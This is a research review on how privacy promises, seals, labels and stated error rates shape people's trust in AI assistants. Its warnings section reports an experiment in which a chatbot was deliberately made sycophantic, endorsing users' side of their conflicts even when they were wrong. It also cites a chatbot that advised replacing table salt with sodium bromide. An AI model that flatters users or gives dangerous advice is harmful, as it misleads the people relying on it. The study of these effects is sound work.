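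Participants also bid for a label that would guarantee a second round without leaks. The label could save them at most 15 coins, the difference between the two baskets. People who had chosen the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, and the others bid 13.6. Erlei and colleagues see this as strong demand for privacy labels, but bids were much the same in the lottery groups, who were buying protection from an extra charge rather than a leak. Bids could range from 0 to 30, so random bids would have averaged 15. After the experimenters revealed the outcome, people whose data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 or 4 coins, while those who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs. This is better evidence that leaks matter in themselves.

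### When people see the errors

Descriptions of accuracy may matter less once people have used a product. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) told people how accurate a model was and then let them see how well it did. Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could depend on what people observed.

People also respond to more than the number of errors. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 364 people watched an AI classify 14 images, to find either security risks for the military or content harmful to children on social media. Comparison groups saw no errors. Everyone else saw exactly one error, a false alarm that was either mild or severe and came first, last or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust in the AI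 from 1 to 5.

Trust averaged 2.72 after a severe error in the last image and 3.35 after a mild error in the same position. One participant said, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The AI was right on 13 of 14 images in both cases, or about 93 percent.

It makes sense to trust an AI less after a severe error, since such errors do more harm. A tax assistant that leaves out half of someone's income is likely to cause a penalty, unlike one that misspells a street name. It is harder to justify trusting an AI more or less because of when an error occurs, since the position of a single error among 14 images is very little help in predicting future performance. Yet some people who saw an error at the start reported that the run of correct answers afterwards had persuaded them to trust the AI.

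The effect of timing varied by task. The clear differences between particular groups were all in the military task, where a severe error at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error. In the social media task, the corresponding drop of 0.55 points was not statistically significant. Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, so the study could easily have missed moderate effects. When Freel and colleagues left out the people who saw no errors, the effects of severity and timing only just remained significant, and the evidence that they reinforced each other weakened.

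These participants could learn from errors because they could see at a glance that a harmless picture was harmless. Someone using a tax assistant may learn of an error only when the tax office writes to her a year later. Until then, the assistant may seem to work well.

### Why people use AI they don't trust

YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* (October 2026) reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite their concerns about privacy and trust. Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (October 2026) reports that three in five are not fans of the AI giants. If both figures hold for the whole population, at least one Briton in ten uses AI weekly without being a fan of these companies. In the United States, Zou found that only 35 to 37 percent of each major assistant's users say they trust AI in general.

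In a survey experiment published in 2023, Kreps and colleagues found a "trust paradox" in how Americans judged AI for uses such as surgery, self-driving cars and police surveillance. People's willingness to see AI used exceeded their trust in it, and the gap was especially clear for police surveillance. They gave several reasons for accepting AI that did not require trust, including fear of missing out, gains in efficiency and hope that later versions would be better.

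The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek is a well-known case of people using a product despite privacy warnings, though many downloaded it before they could have heard the warnings. In late January 2025 it became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Under its privacy policy, the company kept users' data on servers in China, and within days Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Because of this timing, the early downloads don't show that people had weighed the risk and accepted it.

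In Zou's June 2026 survey of American AI users, 44.5 percent had heard of DeepSeek and 9.7 percent had used it in the past month, which is 22 percent of those who knew of it. The American assistant Perplexity was about as well known, at 46.8 percent, and 22 percent of those who knew of it had also used it in the past month. The warnings therefore had no obvious effect on DeepSeek's use compared with Perplexity's. They may still have reduced it, because the two products differ in many ways and DeepSeek might have attracted more users without the warnings. Only 0.6 percent of the sample used DeepSeek as their main assistant.

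An AI that is often wrong can still save time, which is one reason to use it without trusting it. Suppose a user takes 30 minutes to write a letter to the tax office and 5 minutes to check an AI's draft. If half the drafts are useless and she has to start again, she spends an average of 5 + 0.5 × 30 = 20 minutes per letter, saving 10. She can use the AI every day without trusting any draft until she has read it. This works only when checking is much quicker than doing the work and she can recognise a bad draft.

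Usefulness also seems to matter for government chatbots. In *When citizens meet the chatbot*, Alishani and Homburg (2025) found that people in Estonia were more likely to intend to use these chatbots if they considered them useful or trusted technology. *AI-driven public services and the privacy paradox* reports another experiment, with 1,048 people, in which the amount of personal information an app demanded did not affect whether people would download it to use a public service, even though they had general concerns about privacy. The privacy paradox is the common finding that people say they care about privacy but do little to protect it.

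Other people have little choice. Zou found that only 28 percent of Microsoft Copilot users with a paid plan pay for it themselves, while an employer or school provides it for the rest. Someone whose employer has bought one assistant and built it into her email may use it daily whatever she thinks of its privacy or accuracy.

More than 80 percent of Zou's participants were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but roughly 60 percent did not know whether their assistant trained on those conversations. Zou argues that knowledge matters more than concern, because people who knew the training policy used 0.34 more protective tools, such as temporary chats, while each extra point of concern on a five-point scale went with only 0.17 more. But this comparison, like rankings in choice experiments, depends on the range considered. Moving from the lowest level of concern to the highest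 goes with 4 × 0.17 = 0.68 more tools, twice the figure for knowledge.

Trust in AI may lead people to share their data. Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions*, asked 240 people how willing they would be to give health information to an imaginary sleep app. People who trusted AI more were more willing to share, while concern about privacy made no significant difference. The trust questions covered how reliable and predictable people thought AI was. So believing that AI performs well may make people less careful with their data, the reverse of the spillover that a privacy label might cause. But the participants did not share any data with the app, and the researchers measured trust without trying to change it, so some other trait, such as general optimism about technology, could explain both the trust and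 the willingness to share.

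## Why might people infer good behaviour from good data handling?

A user who infers accuracy from a privacy promise may be following a mental shortcut. She may also be reasoning well, if companies that protect data tend to build reliable products. Psychologists have described several shortcuts that could explain the inference, and basic probability theory shows when it is sound.

### Three psychological explanations

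People often answer an easier question in place of a hard one. Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, call this attribute substitution. Most users can't easily judge whether an assistant will calculate their tax correctly, because they would need to know the tax rules. It is easier to judge whether the company seems decent, and a promise to delete conversations gives them some evidence of that. A user may then judge the assistant's calculations by her opinion of the company.

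Attribute substitution, the mental process of answering an easier question in place of a harder one, could cause the pattern in trust scores where privacy substitutes for reliability. If it does, people who see a privacy promise should give higher estimates of the AI's accuracy. The promise should matter less once they know the error rate, because they no longer need the easier question.

The halo effect is the tendency to rate someone's separate qualities too similarly because of a general impression of them. A teacher who likes a pupil's manners, for example, may mark the pupil's essay too generously. If a privacy promise creates a halo, it should improve ratings of qualities unrelated to data or accuracy, such as an AI assistant's speed. The effect should also work in reverse, so that news of high accuracy makes people feel their data is safer. Telling people the assistant's error rate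 might weaken the halo without removing it, just as the teacher may mark too generously even after reading the essay.

De Almeida and colleagues' label may have created this kind of halo, since it generally raised belief in a system's goodwill about as much as belief in its competence.

Hsee's (1996) evaluability hypothesis holds that people judging a single option give little weight to attributes that are hard to evaluate on their own, even important ones. This does not require any mistaken belief about accuracy. In an experiment by Hsee (1998), people who saw only one dinnerware set thought better of a set with 24 unbroken pieces than of a larger set that had those 24, seven more unbroken pieces and some broken ones. Anyone can see that a broken plate is bad, but few people know whether 24 pieces is a lot. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one.

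An error rate is hard to judge on its own. Someone who reads that an assistant gets 4 percent of tax questions wrong may not know whether that is good, but "we never train on your data" is plainly good. They may base their trust on the promise even though they care more about errors and have not changed their estimate of how often the assistant makes them. If so, publishing an error rate alone would do little to reduce the influence of privacy assurance, and publishing it next to a competitor's would do more.

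In the health care choice experiments, where accuracy usually mattered more than privacy, participants compared two options side by side, which Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues call joint evaluation. A person who downloads one tax assistant has nothing to compare it with, so she may give accuracy less weight than those experiments imply. However, Sunstein (2018) notes in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that experiments do not settle whether either way of judging is reliable. For example, a side-by-side comparison can make the difference between 96 and 97 percent accuracy look important to someone who will check every answer anyway.

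### When the inference is rational

A user free of all these habits could still reason from a privacy badge to a reliable product. Suppose that half the vendors of tax assistants are careful and half are careless. A careful vendor's product is reliable with probability 0.9, and a careless vendor's with probability 0.5. If she knows nothing else about a vendor, the probability that its product is reliable is

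0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

Now suppose that 80 percent of careful vendors and 40 percent of careless ones show a privacy badge. Out of 100 vendors, 40 careful and 20 careless ones show it, so a vendor with a badge is careful with probability 40/60, or 2/3. The probability that its product is reliable is then

2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.77

She is right to expect a better product, but only slightly better. Even if only careful vendors showed the badge, the probability that the product is reliable could not rise above 0.90, because some careful vendors make unreliable products.

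The result depends on which vendors show the badge.

| Careful vendors with a badge | Careless vendors with a badge | Probability of reliability, badge | Probability of reliability, no badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.66 | 0.82 |

If careful and careless vendors show the badge equally often, users can't use it to tell them apart. If careless vendors show it more often, users who look for it end up with worse products. That could happen if careless vendors have more need to reassure people, or if careful ones think their reputation is enough.

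In this model, the badge is evidence of reliability only because it suggests that the vendor is careful. If the user learns for certain that the product is reliable, her probability for that is 1 with or without the badge. The badge may still suggest that the vendor is careful, but the user cared about that only to predict reliability.

Real evidence is less certain, but the badge still adds little to it. Suppose that 95 percent of reliable products and 10 percent of unreliable ones pass an independent test, whoever makes them. A pass raises the probability of reliability from 0.70 to 0.957. If the vendor also has the badge from the first row of the table, the probability is 0.969. The badge therefore adds 6.7 percentage points without the test result and 1.2 points with it.

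If trust followed these probabilities on a scale from 0 to 100, the interaction coefficient in the four-group experiment would be about −5.5. Even a perfectly rational user would show substitution, so a negative interaction would not prove that people are confused about what a privacy badge means. To test for confusion, researchers would also need to know how much more common the badge is among reliable products than among unreliable ones, and whether people's estimates rise by about the right amount.

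The privacy badge can regain its value if the user doubts the reliability evidence. When a vendor reports its own error rate, a badge that suggests the vendor is honest gives the user a reason to believe the figure. Privacy assurance and reliability evidence could then be complements.

### Privacy seals on websites

The numbers in the model are invented, but Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, measured the equivalent for websites. Adverse selection occurs when an offer mainly attracts the people or companies that others least want to deal with, as when bad drivers buy the most car insurance. Edelman examined two privacy seals, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, across about half a million popular sites.

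He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that visited them automatically. Its software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and looked for spyware, which secretly monitors what people do on their computers.

| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
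| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe had certified 0.17 percent of the trustworthy sites and 0.38 percent of the untrustworthy ones. Its seal was 2.2 times as common among untrustworthy sites, a stronger version of the case in which careless vendors show the badge more often. Almost 95 percent of certified sites were still trustworthy, so visitors had no reason to avoid them altogether, but they would have been wrong to think certified sites safer than the rest.

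The study is relevant to AI because TRUSTe's seal covered privacy, while SiteAdvisor mostly tested other conduct. The seal did not restrict what software a site offered or how many emails it sent. One certified site promised free gifts, and researchers who gave it an email address received 485 messages a week. In effect, Edelman tested whether a privacy seal predicts good behaviour that the seal does not cover.

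He blames lax checks. TRUSTe charged fees to the companies it certified, and relied largely on their own assessments and on complaints from users. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. BBBOnLine vetted applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which handles complaints about businesses. Its members seem to have behaved better. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven at the average rate, but the difference is not statistically significant. BBBOnLine was also slow to approve applicants, and it later closed its privacy programme to new ones.

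In January 1998 TRUSTe had 28 members, and none were untrustworthy by Edelman's measure. In January 2006 it had 1,554 members, and 3.4 percent were untrustworthy. Edelman suggests that users learn slowly, so worse companies can profit for years from the reputation of the first members. However, he had no data on how the early members behaved at the time and judged them by their later behaviour.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both statements are compatible with Edelman's figures, because a site can improve and still be worse than average. A better objection is that TRUSTe's members ran complicated sites, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than a simple page of text. But when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads,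 certified ones were still significantly worse. He also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

The study shows that, in a real market, a privacy seal can be a bad sign and still survive for years. This may not carry over to AI, since AI vendors may differ from the websites of 2006 and spyware is a different problem from a wrong answer. Still, a user who sees one badge on one product can't tell which row of the vendor table describes its vendor.

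### What people think a "privacy policy" promises

Some people also overestimate the privacy assurance itself. A privacy policy describes what a company does with personal data, which may include sharing it widely. *Persistent Misperceptions* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2018) brings together six surveys of American internet users from 2003 to 2015. In each survey, most people who gave an answer (54 to 73 percent, depending partly on the wording) thought that having a privacy policy meant keeping data confidential or not sharing it.

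Three of the surveys used almost the same false statement, that a site with a privacy policy cannot share a visitor's information without permission. Among respondents who answered true or false, the share who wrongly thought it true fell from 73 percent in 2009 to 65 percent in 2012 and 63 percent in 2015. Among all respondents, the share was roughly 62, 53 and 58 percent, so there was no steady improvement.

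Turow told Pew Research Center that many people don't read privacy policies and "simply look at the label". Nearly every company publishes a privacy policy, so in the vendor model having one cannot help a user pick out the careful companies. She may still count it in a company's favour if she takes it as a promise of confidentiality. If she then also infers accuracy from good data handling, her inference rests on a promise the company never made.

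People who misread the label also tended to be more satisfied with the law. In both 2009 and 2012, 62 percent of them agreed that existing laws and practices protected privacy reasonably well. Among those who understood the label, 44 percent agreed in 2009 and 40 percent in 2012. One belief may have led to the other, but people who generally think well of companies might hold both.

More recent research shows as much doubt as false confidence. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues surveyed 2,014 adults for *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (2023). Eighty-two percent did not know that the main US health privacy law lets exercise and fertility apps sell users' data to marketers, but 45 percent said they didn't know and 37 percent gave a wrong answer. Eighty percent also agreed that what companies learn about them online can harm them. People this wary might not find a privacy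 statement comforting.

### Privacy information that lowers trust

Privacy assurance can reduce trust. In a field study and several online experiments reported in *The Bulletproof Glass Effect*, Brough, Norton and colleagues (2022) found that formal privacy notices reduced trust and interest in buying, even when they emphasised protection or left out any worrying practices. Most managers had expected a notice to make customers feel more secure. The title refers to bulletproof glass, which protects people but also makes them wonder why they need it.

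This reaction can be rational, since a notice may remind a customer of data collection she had overlooked. But the experiments suggest that people respond to more than the protection on offer. Adding a friendly phrase, which the researchers call a benevolence cue, removed the notice's negative effect. *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (Beck and Sanwal, 2023) gives the example "We care about protecting your privacy!" and reports an interview in which the researchers said that a notice with such a cue led to more interest in buying than no notice at all. The cue took up six of the 22 words in that experiment's notice. Cues like these give customers no legal protection, as Brough points out in WPTV's *Push for tighter cybersecurity has side effects for workers, shoppers*.

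The large effect of six words that contain no promise makes more sense if readers are answering an easier question than how safe their data is, such as whether the company cares about them. This gives a little support to attribute substitution, although the question people replaced was about privacy, not product quality.

Privacy notices did no harm among customers who already had a reason to distrust the company, and Beck and Sanwal report that the notices helped. Many people already distrust AI companies with their data, so the same might be true of privacy notices for AI products.

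*Sharing information with AI (versus a human) impairs brand trust* (Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli, 2024) also reports a loss of trust, but one caused by the AI rather than by a privacy notice. People who imagined giving personal information to an AI customer representative trusted the brand less than people who imagined giving it to a human. They expected the AI to pass the information to more people, which made them feel more exploited.

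In one of the experiments, 484 people imagined telling a financial advice company about their savings. Half of them also read that the call was encrypted and that the company would not share details of the call with third parties. All the participants then rated their trust in the brand from 1 to 7.

| Representative | Trust without the assurance | Trust with the assurance | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
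| AI | 3.96 | 4.66 | 0.70 |
| Human | 4.85 | 5.09 | 0.24 |

This is only partly evidence against privacy assurance, because the assurance raised trust in the company that used AI. It seems to have raised trust in that company more than in the company with a human representative, although the difference is borderline statistically significant.

The assurance probably worked by relieving a worry about data. People who imagined talking to the AI rated the size of the likely audience for their information at 3.98 out of 7 without the assurance and 3.11 with it. Lefkeli and colleagues did not ask in this experiment whether people also thought the AI gave better financial advice, and nothing suggests that they did.

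A pilot study measured perceived competence among 400 people, half of whom imagined giving their contact details to a representative during a call. Sharing the details made no significant difference to how competent the representative seemed. This hints that people judge privacy and competence separately. But the test is weak because sharing the details did not make people expect a larger audience either, so it may not have worried them.

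### Is privacy special?

Other cues can make people think an AI is more accurate, even when those cues are worthless as evidence. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans answers that Google's AI had written to questions such as how often adults need vaccines. Broken or invented reference links raised trust in the answers as much as valid links did. The trust scale included whether the answer was accurate, believable and complete, so the links probably changed people's beliefs about accuracy and not just how much they liked the product.

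Readers have some reason to trust a writer who gives sources, because anyone can check them, but that reason disappears if hardly anyone does. The experiment shows that people can respond to the presence of an assurance without responding to its quality, as they seem to do with the words "privacy policy". It doesn't show that a privacy badge would have the same effect as a reference, because a badge is a less natural sign of accuracy.

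Li and Aral also coloured parts of some answers to show how confident the AI was in them. The colouring lowered trust whether the confidence shown was high or low. People trusted answers more when they read that most other users had found them helpful, even though the researchers had picked the percentages of satisfied users at random. Companies may therefore find it more profitable to display popularity than uncertainty. They might also find it more profitable to display privacy badges than error rates, but the experiment tested neither.

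A cue about one quality of an AI system sometimes barely changes how people judge its other qualities. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant next to a post. For some people it only summarised the post, while for others it also tagged the topic and checked facts. Some people also saw a short explanation of its output. Those who saw all three functions thought the assistant could do more kinds of things, but they did not reliably rate it higher for intelligence, ability, integrity or benevolence. The explanation made no reliable difference to any of these ratings.

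Yet people who considered the assistant intelligent also tended to think it was honest and had their interests at heart. In a survey, this would look like a halo effect, with perceived intelligence raising the other ratings. The experiment can't confirm that, because neither display reliably raised perceived intelligence. People who like AI may simply rate it highly on everything. With 270 participants and one brief encounter, Mao and colleagues could also have missed small effects.

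If a halo effect is at work, information about an AI's behaviour should also affect beliefs about privacy. In *Generative AI in healthcare*, Wang, Legg and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people in the UK to imagine being patients who consult ChatGPT. It either made a diagnosis or commented on a doctor's, and it gave its reasons, stated that it was 81 percent sure, or did neither. Perceived privacy changed even though the researchers did not vary what participants knew about data handling.

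| ChatGPT's role | Explanation | Trust (1 to 5) | Perceived privacy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on a doctor's diagnosis | Reasons | 3.14 | 4.05 |
| Comments on a doctor's diagnosis | 81% sure | 2.89 | 4.01 |
| Comments on a doctor's diagnosis | None | 2.75 | 3.83 |
| Makes the diagnosis | Reasons | 2.66 | 3.79 |
| Makes the diagnosis | 81% sure | 2.85 | 3.97 |
| Makes the diagnosis | None | 2.85 | 4.02 |

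Trust and perceived privacy were both highest when ChatGPT gave reasons for a doctor's diagnosis and lowest when it gave reasons for its own. A halo effect would produce this pattern. However, the differences in perceived privacy were small, at most 0.26 points on a seven-point scale.

The result may also have a simpler cause, because each row of the table comes from different medical cases. When ChatGPT gave reasons for its own diagnosis, the patients were a man with diabetes and a 19-year-old who turned out to be pregnant. When it gave a diagnosis without reasons, the cases were chickenpox and eczema. People may be more anxious about others learning of a pregnancy than of a rash. A change in perceived privacy would be much better evidence of a halo if everyone had read about the same patients and only the explanation had varied.

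## How should AI assurance be communicated so that people read it correctly?

If people read more into a privacy promise than it contains, better wording might help. The aim is calibrated trust, but companies and governments often simply want people to trust AI more. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, thinks this is a mistake, because more trust is no improvement if it goes to someone who doesn't deserve it. In her view, an institution should be trustworthy, give people evidence to judge it by, and accept that some of them will decide not to trust it.

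In a 2013 talk, O'Neill said she trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it makes itself vulnerable to her by taking them back without asking questions. The maker of a tax assistant could similarly promise to pay any penalty that a wrong answer causes. If one user in 100 gets a £300 penalty, the promise costs £3 per user. If one in five does, it costs £60, which a careless maker probably can't afford. A promise to delete conversations costs about the same however often the assistant is wrong, so it is much weaker evidence of accuracy.

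O'Neill also warned that publishing more information doesn't necessarily help people to judge. By her standard, "your data is private and secure" is poor evidence because users can't check it, and so is a 200-page system card, because hardly any users can understand it.

### Why reliability is harder to label than privacy

A privacy rule, such as deleting conversations after thirty days, can cover every user and every subject, but an error rate is always measured on a particular set of questions.

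Suppose the tax assistant is tested on 900 questions about salaries and gets 9 wrong, then on 100 questions about self-employment and gets 31 wrong. Its overall error rate is 4 percent, but the rate is 1 percent for salaries and 31 percent for self-employment. A self-employed plumber who reads "96 percent accurate" will trust the assistant far too much. If the test had equal numbers of both kinds of question, the same assistant would have an error rate of 16 percent, so a company can improve its figure just by using a larger share of easy questions.

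The user's expertise also matters. An accountant knows which facts to include in a question and may notice a strange answer, while a beginner may leave out a fact that changes her tax bill. The error rate may also change whenever the company updates the model.

An average error rate also doesn't show how serious the errors are, because it counts a dangerous answer the same as a wrong date. *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, published in July 2026 by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), cites a user who ended up in hospital after following a chatbot's advice to replace table salt with sodium bromide.

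Reporting severe errors separately helps, but ordinary tests are too small to rule them out. If 0.3 percent of answers are dangerous, a test of 1,000 questions will produce none about 5 percent of the time (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). A company that finds none can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below 0.3 percent. At a million answers a week, that could still mean up to 3,000 dangerous ones.

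Privacy promises can fail as well, but a user can at least understand what the company has promised without knowing which questions someone tested.

### One seal or separate grades

A single seal for privacy, accuracy and conduct is easy to read, but it can hide large differences between products. Suppose one assistant scores 95 out of 100 for privacy, 60 for accuracy and 85 for conduct, and another scores 60, 95 and 85. Both average 80 and get the same seal, because averaging lets a high privacy score substitute for a low accuracy score. An overall grade equal to the lowest of the three scores would prevent this, but both assistants would then get 60, and users would still need separate grades to tell which one had the accuracy problem.

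Combined grades can confuse people who work with AI. For *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, most of whom used or built AI at work, about labels for two image-recognition models. Each label was modelled on the European Union's energy labels for appliances. It combined energy use, accuracy, speed and robustness into an overall grade and also showed each result in colour. The interviewees liked how quickly they could read the labels, but 20 of their comments expressed confusion about the combined grade, often because they didn't know how much each property counted.

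Separate grades caused misunderstandings too. "Robustness" on these labels meant that the model still worked when someone tampered with an image to fool it. One interviewee took it to mean "that the model hallucinates very little". He could easily have trusted a model's facts because of a test that didn't measure factual accuracy. "Wrong answers per 100 questions" would be harder to misread than "robustness" or "reliability".

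The properties shown on a label may also affect what people care about. When the interviewees discussed their general requirements for AI, they talked mostly about the quality of its results. After seeing the labels, they mentioned energy use as often as accuracy. Fischer and colleagues conclude that labels can work as nudges. If so, a label that covers only privacy might lead people to think less about accuracy. However, the interviewers had asked the interviewees to rate the importance of each property on the label, which would have made them talk about energy anyway.

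Several interviewees wanted to adjust the weights in the overall grade to suit their own needs. This would help buyers who know what they need, but sellers could also choose weights that raise their own product's grade.

### Pass or fail, or several levels

A pass-or-fail mark works well when everyone needs the same minimum, as with an electrical plug. AI assistants are used for tasks that need different levels of reliability. An assistant that is right 95 percent of the time may be good enough to draft a letter that the user will read before sending, but not to calculate a tax bill that nobody will check. A label that shows one of several levels, or the test result itself, lets each user decide whether the assistant is good enough for her task.

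A compulsory label with several levels can also lower trust, because it would show users which products are bad. With a voluntary pass mark, users never see a failing result.

Any boundary between grades is less exact than it looks. Suppose an assistant passes if it answers at least 950 of 1,000 questions correctly. An assistant whose true accuracy is 94.5 percent would pass about one time in four by luck, and adding more grades creates more boundaries where this can happen. Printing the score next to the grade would show how close the product was to the boundary.

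Colour coding also needs explaining. One of Fischer and colleagues' interviewees asked, "what does it mean for me when it is green?" Several didn't notice that the icons were coloured until they saw the second label. Comparison seems to help, as Hsee's work would suggest, so a label could show the product's result next to a typical result for similar products.

### Who does the testing

Most people would rather not let a company assess its own work, but it is hard to find an assessor everyone trusts. Fischer and colleagues' interviewees most often chose an independent authority, but they disagreed about who that should be, and nearly half worried that an authority might be biased, bribed or tricked. Edelman's findings about TRUSTe's lax checks support this worry.

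Outside testers also need access to information, but the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that companies may refuse to share it because they consider it commercially confidential. A company may also be able to design a more thorough test than an outsider because it knows its own product.

It would be cheaper for the company to run the full test and for an outsider to repeat part of it with new questions. The questions need to be new because a company can train its model on a test it has already seen. Suppose the company reports an error rate of 4 percent, and the outsider asks 200 questions of the same kind. If the reported rate is right, she should expect about 8 wrong answers. If she finds 20, the company's figure is almost certainly too low, because a model with a 4 percent error rate would get that many wrong less than one time in a thousand. But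 a sample of 200 would not catch a small understatement of the error rate, and it would probably miss rare, severe errors.

### How long a result lasts

A fixed-term certificate can remain valid after the product it covers has changed. If a company updates its model every six weeks, the tested version is in use for only the first six weeks of a one-year certificate, and later versions are in use for the other 46. At that pace, even the Digital Trust Label's two audits in three years would miss most updates.

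Buckley (2026), in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, published by the British technology trade body techUK, calls for a move from one-off assessments to ongoing monitoring. For a consumer product, the label could name the version tested and expire when the company replaces that version. The company could renew the label by repeating the same questions, which should cost much less than a full audit. Requiring this after every minor change might discourage companies from fixing faults, so someone would have to decide which changes require renewal.

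IMDA's guidelines suggest that a company should update its information after switching to a model that reasons very differently, changing its content filters substantially or adding a feature such as web browsing. It need not do so after a new screen design or a routine security patch. This distinction seems sensible, but the company decides whether a change is significant, and it may not know until it has repeated the test.

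### Right 96 times or wrong 4 times

The same test result can sound better or worse depending on how a company words it. Hunsicker, König and Langer, in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people to choose an AI system for an organisation to use in medicine, hiring, lending or criminal justice. The options were 75 percent accurate and fully transparent, 85 percent accurate and partly transparent, or 95 percent accurate and not transparent. Half the participants read accuracy rates, such as 85 percent, while the others read the matching error rates, such as 15 percent. Both groups also saw the figure as a number of cases out of 100.

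People who read accuracy rates trusted the system they chose 0.18 points more on a five-point scale and rated its competence 0.17 points higher. These effects are small, but they came from wording alone. People who chose the 85 percent system also rated its competence 0.17 points higher than people who chose the 75 percent system rated theirs. The wording therefore affected rated competence about as much as ten percentage points of accuracy, although the people in the second comparison had picked different systems for their own reasons.

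The wording had no clear effect on which system people chose, perhaps partly because they could compare three figures side by side, unlike a user looking at a single product. A label could give both numbers, as in "96 right and 4 wrong out of 100", to avoid favouring either wording, but Hunsicker and colleagues did not test this.

Companies may persuade people most by not stating an AI's accuracy. Hunsicker and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and Song (2020) in which people solved a problem with help from an AI. They accepted its advice more often when they read that it was 80 percent accurate than when they read that it was wrong 20 percent of the time, but they accepted it most often when they read nothing about accuracy. A figure above 80 percent might have had a different effect. If the result holds for consumer products, a company with a mediocre error rate does better by not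 mentioning it and advertising something else, such as privacy. Requiring every company to publish its error rate would remove that advantage.

### Warnings about flattery

Even an accurate warning may change what people think of an AI without much changing what they do. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before analysing the results.

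Each of the 2,610 participants told a chatbot about a real conflict with another person and discussed it over eight messages. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw a banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third read that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw the same warning as the third, plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

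The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on any measured outcome, although recent legislative proposals focus on such disclosures. The table shows the effects of the two stronger banners compared with no banner, in standard deviations, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| What participants reported | Warning about sycophancy | Warning that also mentions harm |
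|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

The warnings lowered trust slightly. An effect of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would trust the AI's performance less than a randomly chosen person who saw no banner about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the warning did nothing.

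The warnings did not reliably make people less sure that they were right or more willing to make amends. The finding about making amends is firmer. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an improvement of less than 0.15 would be too small to matter, and for the stronger warning, the data rule out a rise of more than about 0.09 in willingness to make amends. But they do not rule out a fall of 0.20 in people's belief that they were right. The estimated fall in that belief was 0.09, close to the estimated fall of 0.11 in trust in performance. The paper's title therefore claims a little more than its data establish.

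Every participant in this experiment talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so it can't show how much of the chatbot's influence there was for the warnings to remove. Earlier experiments did find that such chatbots make people less willing to repair conflicts. This experiment also measured only intentions and didn't check whether participants later apologised.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several explanations. Flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and the warnings did not reduce those feelings. People may accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it is flattering them. A warning may also make them think they understand the AI well enough to use it safely.

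Some of these explanations apply less to a tax bill, because a wrong figure doesn't usually make anyone feel understood. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether warnings that a chatbot may make mistakes are similarly limited. Apple put such a warning on its news summaries, so the question matters in practice. Until someone tests this, a company shouldn't assume that telling users its AI's error rate will lead them to check more answers. It could make checking easier by showing each step of the calculation, or have the assistant ask for confirmation before filing a form. Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend changing how the AI behaves, for example by having it ask users questions before taking their side.

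### What public schemes cover

Singapore has come closest to putting privacy and reliability on one consumer label. IMDA's guidelines ask companies that offer chatbots to the public to publish an "info card" covering what the chatbot is for, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data, and how to report a problem. According to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026), Google, Meta, Singapore Airlines and the banks DBS and OCBC are among those that intend to use the guidelines as a reference over the following year.

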